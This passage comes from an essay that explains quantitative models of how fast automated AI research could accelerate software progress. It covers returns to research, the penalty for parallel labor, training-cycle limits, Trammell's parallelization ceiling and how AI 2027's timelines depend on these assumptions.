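| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 13% shorter |

With r at 3 and a first doubling of 30 days, the doubling times add up to 81 days if p is 1 and to 232 days if p is 0.3. In both cases, software would become infinitely good at the end of that time if nothing else intervened. Duplicated work and fixed experiment compute together make the explosion take almost three times as long but don't prevent it.

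Davidson and Houlden's median value of r is 1.2. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, then raised it to 2.8 to count gains in ability as well as efficiency, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger machines to design algorithms for, and to 1.2 because they expected improvements to become harder to find before full automation. Several of these steps are guesses, and 1.2 is close enough to 1 that a modest error in any of them could change the forecast from an intelligence explosion to a slowdown.

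### The first jump in speed

Before the feedback loop gets going, automation itself causes a sudden jump in the pace of research. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden used the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 copies replace each researcher and think 30 times faster. They count speed and numbers separately:

speedup of software progress = 30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 = 15

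The extra copies make software progress 2.8 times faster, and their speed makes it a further 5.5 times faster. Progress would be 5.5 times faster if the extra copies added nothing (λ = 0) and 30 times faster if they duplicated no work (λ = 1), so uncertainty about λ changes the first jump by a factor of about five. The assumption that labor and compute substitute for each other with σ = 1 matters at least as much, because a σ below 1 would cap the whole jump.

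Other methods gave widely varying estimates of the speedup. When AI 2027's forecasters asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, the researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly. Davidson and Houlden report that this implies a 21-fold speedup, given some further assumptions. They also cite an analysis for AI 2027 that estimated a 417-fold speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, whereas Newman's post gives the forecast's multiplier at that milestone as 25. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

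Their simulations also assume that software improvement has a limit. After full automation, training efficiency can rise tenfold another 6 to 16 times, and r falls to zero as software approaches the limit. They found roughly a 60% chance that an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They thought 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how people build AI. By a rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

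Forecasters were arguing about the penalty for parallel work before these models existed. In a discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which concerns an earlier model of Davidson's, one reader agreed that adding researchers to a problem brings diminishing returns. But the reader doubted that the same penalty applies when each existing researcher gets a very capable assistant, or when AI systems do research less separately than people do. This is a reason to distrust values of λ taken from human research, though it doesn't provide a better value.

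Another objection is that these formulas describe a single moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* points out that an elasticity of substitution describes how labor and compute combine in a given period, while an explosion depends on how the feedback loop develops over time. A laboratory might gain little this month from a thousand times as many researchers, yet its progress could still accelerate if each improvement let it learn more from the same chips.

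### Training time and the length of a cycle

Most of these models treat progress as continuous, but a lab has to train a new model before it can use it. Eth and Davidson think this delays progress but doesn't block it. If software improvements make training 30 times more efficient, a lab can use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model better. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, progress can keep accelerating.

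In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs become half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion, software then has to double six times before the pace doubles, instead of about five. This barely changed the results, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose slightly, from 17% to 19%. The rise may come from simulations in which progress is slowing down, because the company can then lengthen its training runs again and get more out of each one.

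The calculation has no minimum length for a training run. That seems reasonable for the first few halvings, since a company with enough chips could train a model of today's size in about a week without much loss of efficiency. But training consists of updates that have to happen in order, and testing takes time too, so the length of a run can't keep halving forever.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the feedback is stronger, each cycle of development amplifies the next, but once research is fast enough, the length of the cycle limits how quickly this can happen. Suppose a new model takes six months of research and two months of training and testing, and each generation of AI halves the research time. Successive models then take 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75 months,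 and none can take less than two months. If each generation also halved the training and testing time, they would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months.

A minimum cycle limits the number of models per year but not how much better each one is. The paper also finds that improvements shared between organizations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even if the feedback inside each organization is too weak to do this alone. A long cycle may therefore matter less to a company that can adopt its competitors' discoveries in the meantime.

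### Trammell's ceiling

All the models that use λ assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether the laboratory starts with a hundred researchers or a hundred billion. In July 2026 Trammell argued that this can't be right, because the standard formula implies that a large enough team of engineers could double the productivity of the robot factory in his example in ten minutes.

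He proposed adding another quantity he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of a production line or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them at once. The technology available at any moment limits how many researchers are useful, but better technology can raise that limit.

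The ceiling exists because training runs and experiments contain long chains of computation, which extra chips don't shorten, and because researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to do next. Trammell also explains that a laboratory can't escape the first problem by trying every possible setting of a model's weights at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Even storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

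He thinks the ceiling has rarely mattered until now, because parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers. If so, nobody can find the ceiling from historical data. A value of λ estimated from a workforce that grew gradually would fit the past well, but could still lead to far too optimistic a forecast for a workforce that suddenly became thousands of times larger.

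What happens after automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual models are right. If it rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

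A variation on the toy model shows the difference. Suppose each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but also triples the research that AI systems can do, because they become cheaper to run and more capable. At the start, all the systems can work usefully at once, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Growth in usable research per doubling of software | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Outcome |
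|---|---|---|
| 3 times (no ceiling) | 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 | Explosion after 18 months |
| 2.5 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 | Explosion after 30 months |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times | 6, 8, 10.7, 14.2 | Progress slows down |

In all four rows, the number and ability of the AI systems grow equally fast relative to software. Someone who knew only those figures and how quickly improvements get harder to find would predict an explosion in every row.

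Trammell lists other ways in which automation could speed up research. AI systems might become better at judging which ideas to pursue, a skill the AI Futures Project's model calls research taste. They presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Future teams of AI systems could also be more diverse than human ones, because developers can alter an artificial network much more easily than a human brain. At present, though, AI systems are much less varied than people, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

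The ceiling therefore matters most if an explosion relies on having many more researchers. Drawing on an estimate by Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden describe a possible explosion in which 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed become 30 million at 120 times human speed. By their exponents, having 1,000 times as many researchers makes progress 7.9 times faster, and having each one think four times faster doubles the pace again. If no more than 30,000 could ever work usefully at once, the 7.9-fold gain would disappear, leaving the doubling from speed and whatever the researchers gained by being much more capable than before, which could be the largest of the three effects.

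Trammell leaves open whether the ceiling will prevent an explosion or even delay one. Copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, so switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. He argues that whether the ceiling keeps rising fast enough is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

To study it, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed helps distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as a project goes on. Researchers could look for the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, then improve the agents' coordination software and see how far that point moves. The second step matters more for forecasts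 because the three cases differ only in how quickly the ceiling rises.

In his technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell also proposes studying past improvements to learn how many depended on earlier ones.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This seems to contradict Trammell's conclusion.

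The model covers several kinds of research that help each other. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological one, progress in each field makes research in the others more productive. In the economic one, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither would be enough alone.

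In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Hardware and spending also grow, so this isn't a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But it suggests that a laboratory whose software feedback loop died out on fixed hardware could still be part of a wider explosion lasting several years.

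The two papers mean different things by a bottleneck. For Davidson and colleagues, it is a task AI can't yet do, so it disappears once AI learns to do it. Tadepalli similarly concluded that the ceiling imposed by tasks only people can do rises as AI takes them over. Trammell's ceiling applies even after AI can do everything, because it concerns how many researchers can work at once. The papers differ on whether progress keeps responding in the same proportion to research inputs as those inputs grow without limit. Standard growth models are built on the premise that it does, which Trammell rejects.

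The two views could be compatible. Trammell describes raising the ceiling as a research problem, so one could add it to the network as another field that AI speeds up. If automation improved the coordination of AI researchers as quickly as it multiplied them, his first case would hold and the explosion would go ahead. But that research would face the same ceiling as any other. Neither paper shows how quickly coordination would improve, and this can't be inferred from how quickly AI takes over tasks.

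### How far the dates depend on the limit

Around the time of AI 2027's release, Lifland gave roughly a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as in its scenario, where superintelligence arrives in December 2027. He thought superhuman coders were most likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028. Another participant in the discussion of Newman's post, who had worked on AI 2027's model, said his median date for human-level AI had moved from around 2060 to around 2031 in three years.

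The limit on parallel labor has little effect on the date of the first superhuman coder. AI 2027 assumed that AI made research only 1.05 to 1.6 times faster in the period just before that milestone. Removing that speedup would lengthen the period by at most 60%. Progress toward the milestone also came partly from growing compute, which doesn't depend on how well AI researchers work together.

The date of superintelligence is far more sensitive to the unaccelerated share, because the forecast compresses 117 years of work into less than two. It is just as sensitive to the 117-year figure, which rests on a series of guesses. One of the forecasters said he got the 95 years for the final step by judging that it would take about one and a half times as many doublings of research effort as the step before. If the final step needed half as many years, an unaccelerated share of 10% would put superintelligence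 8.5 years after the superhuman coder instead of 13.4.
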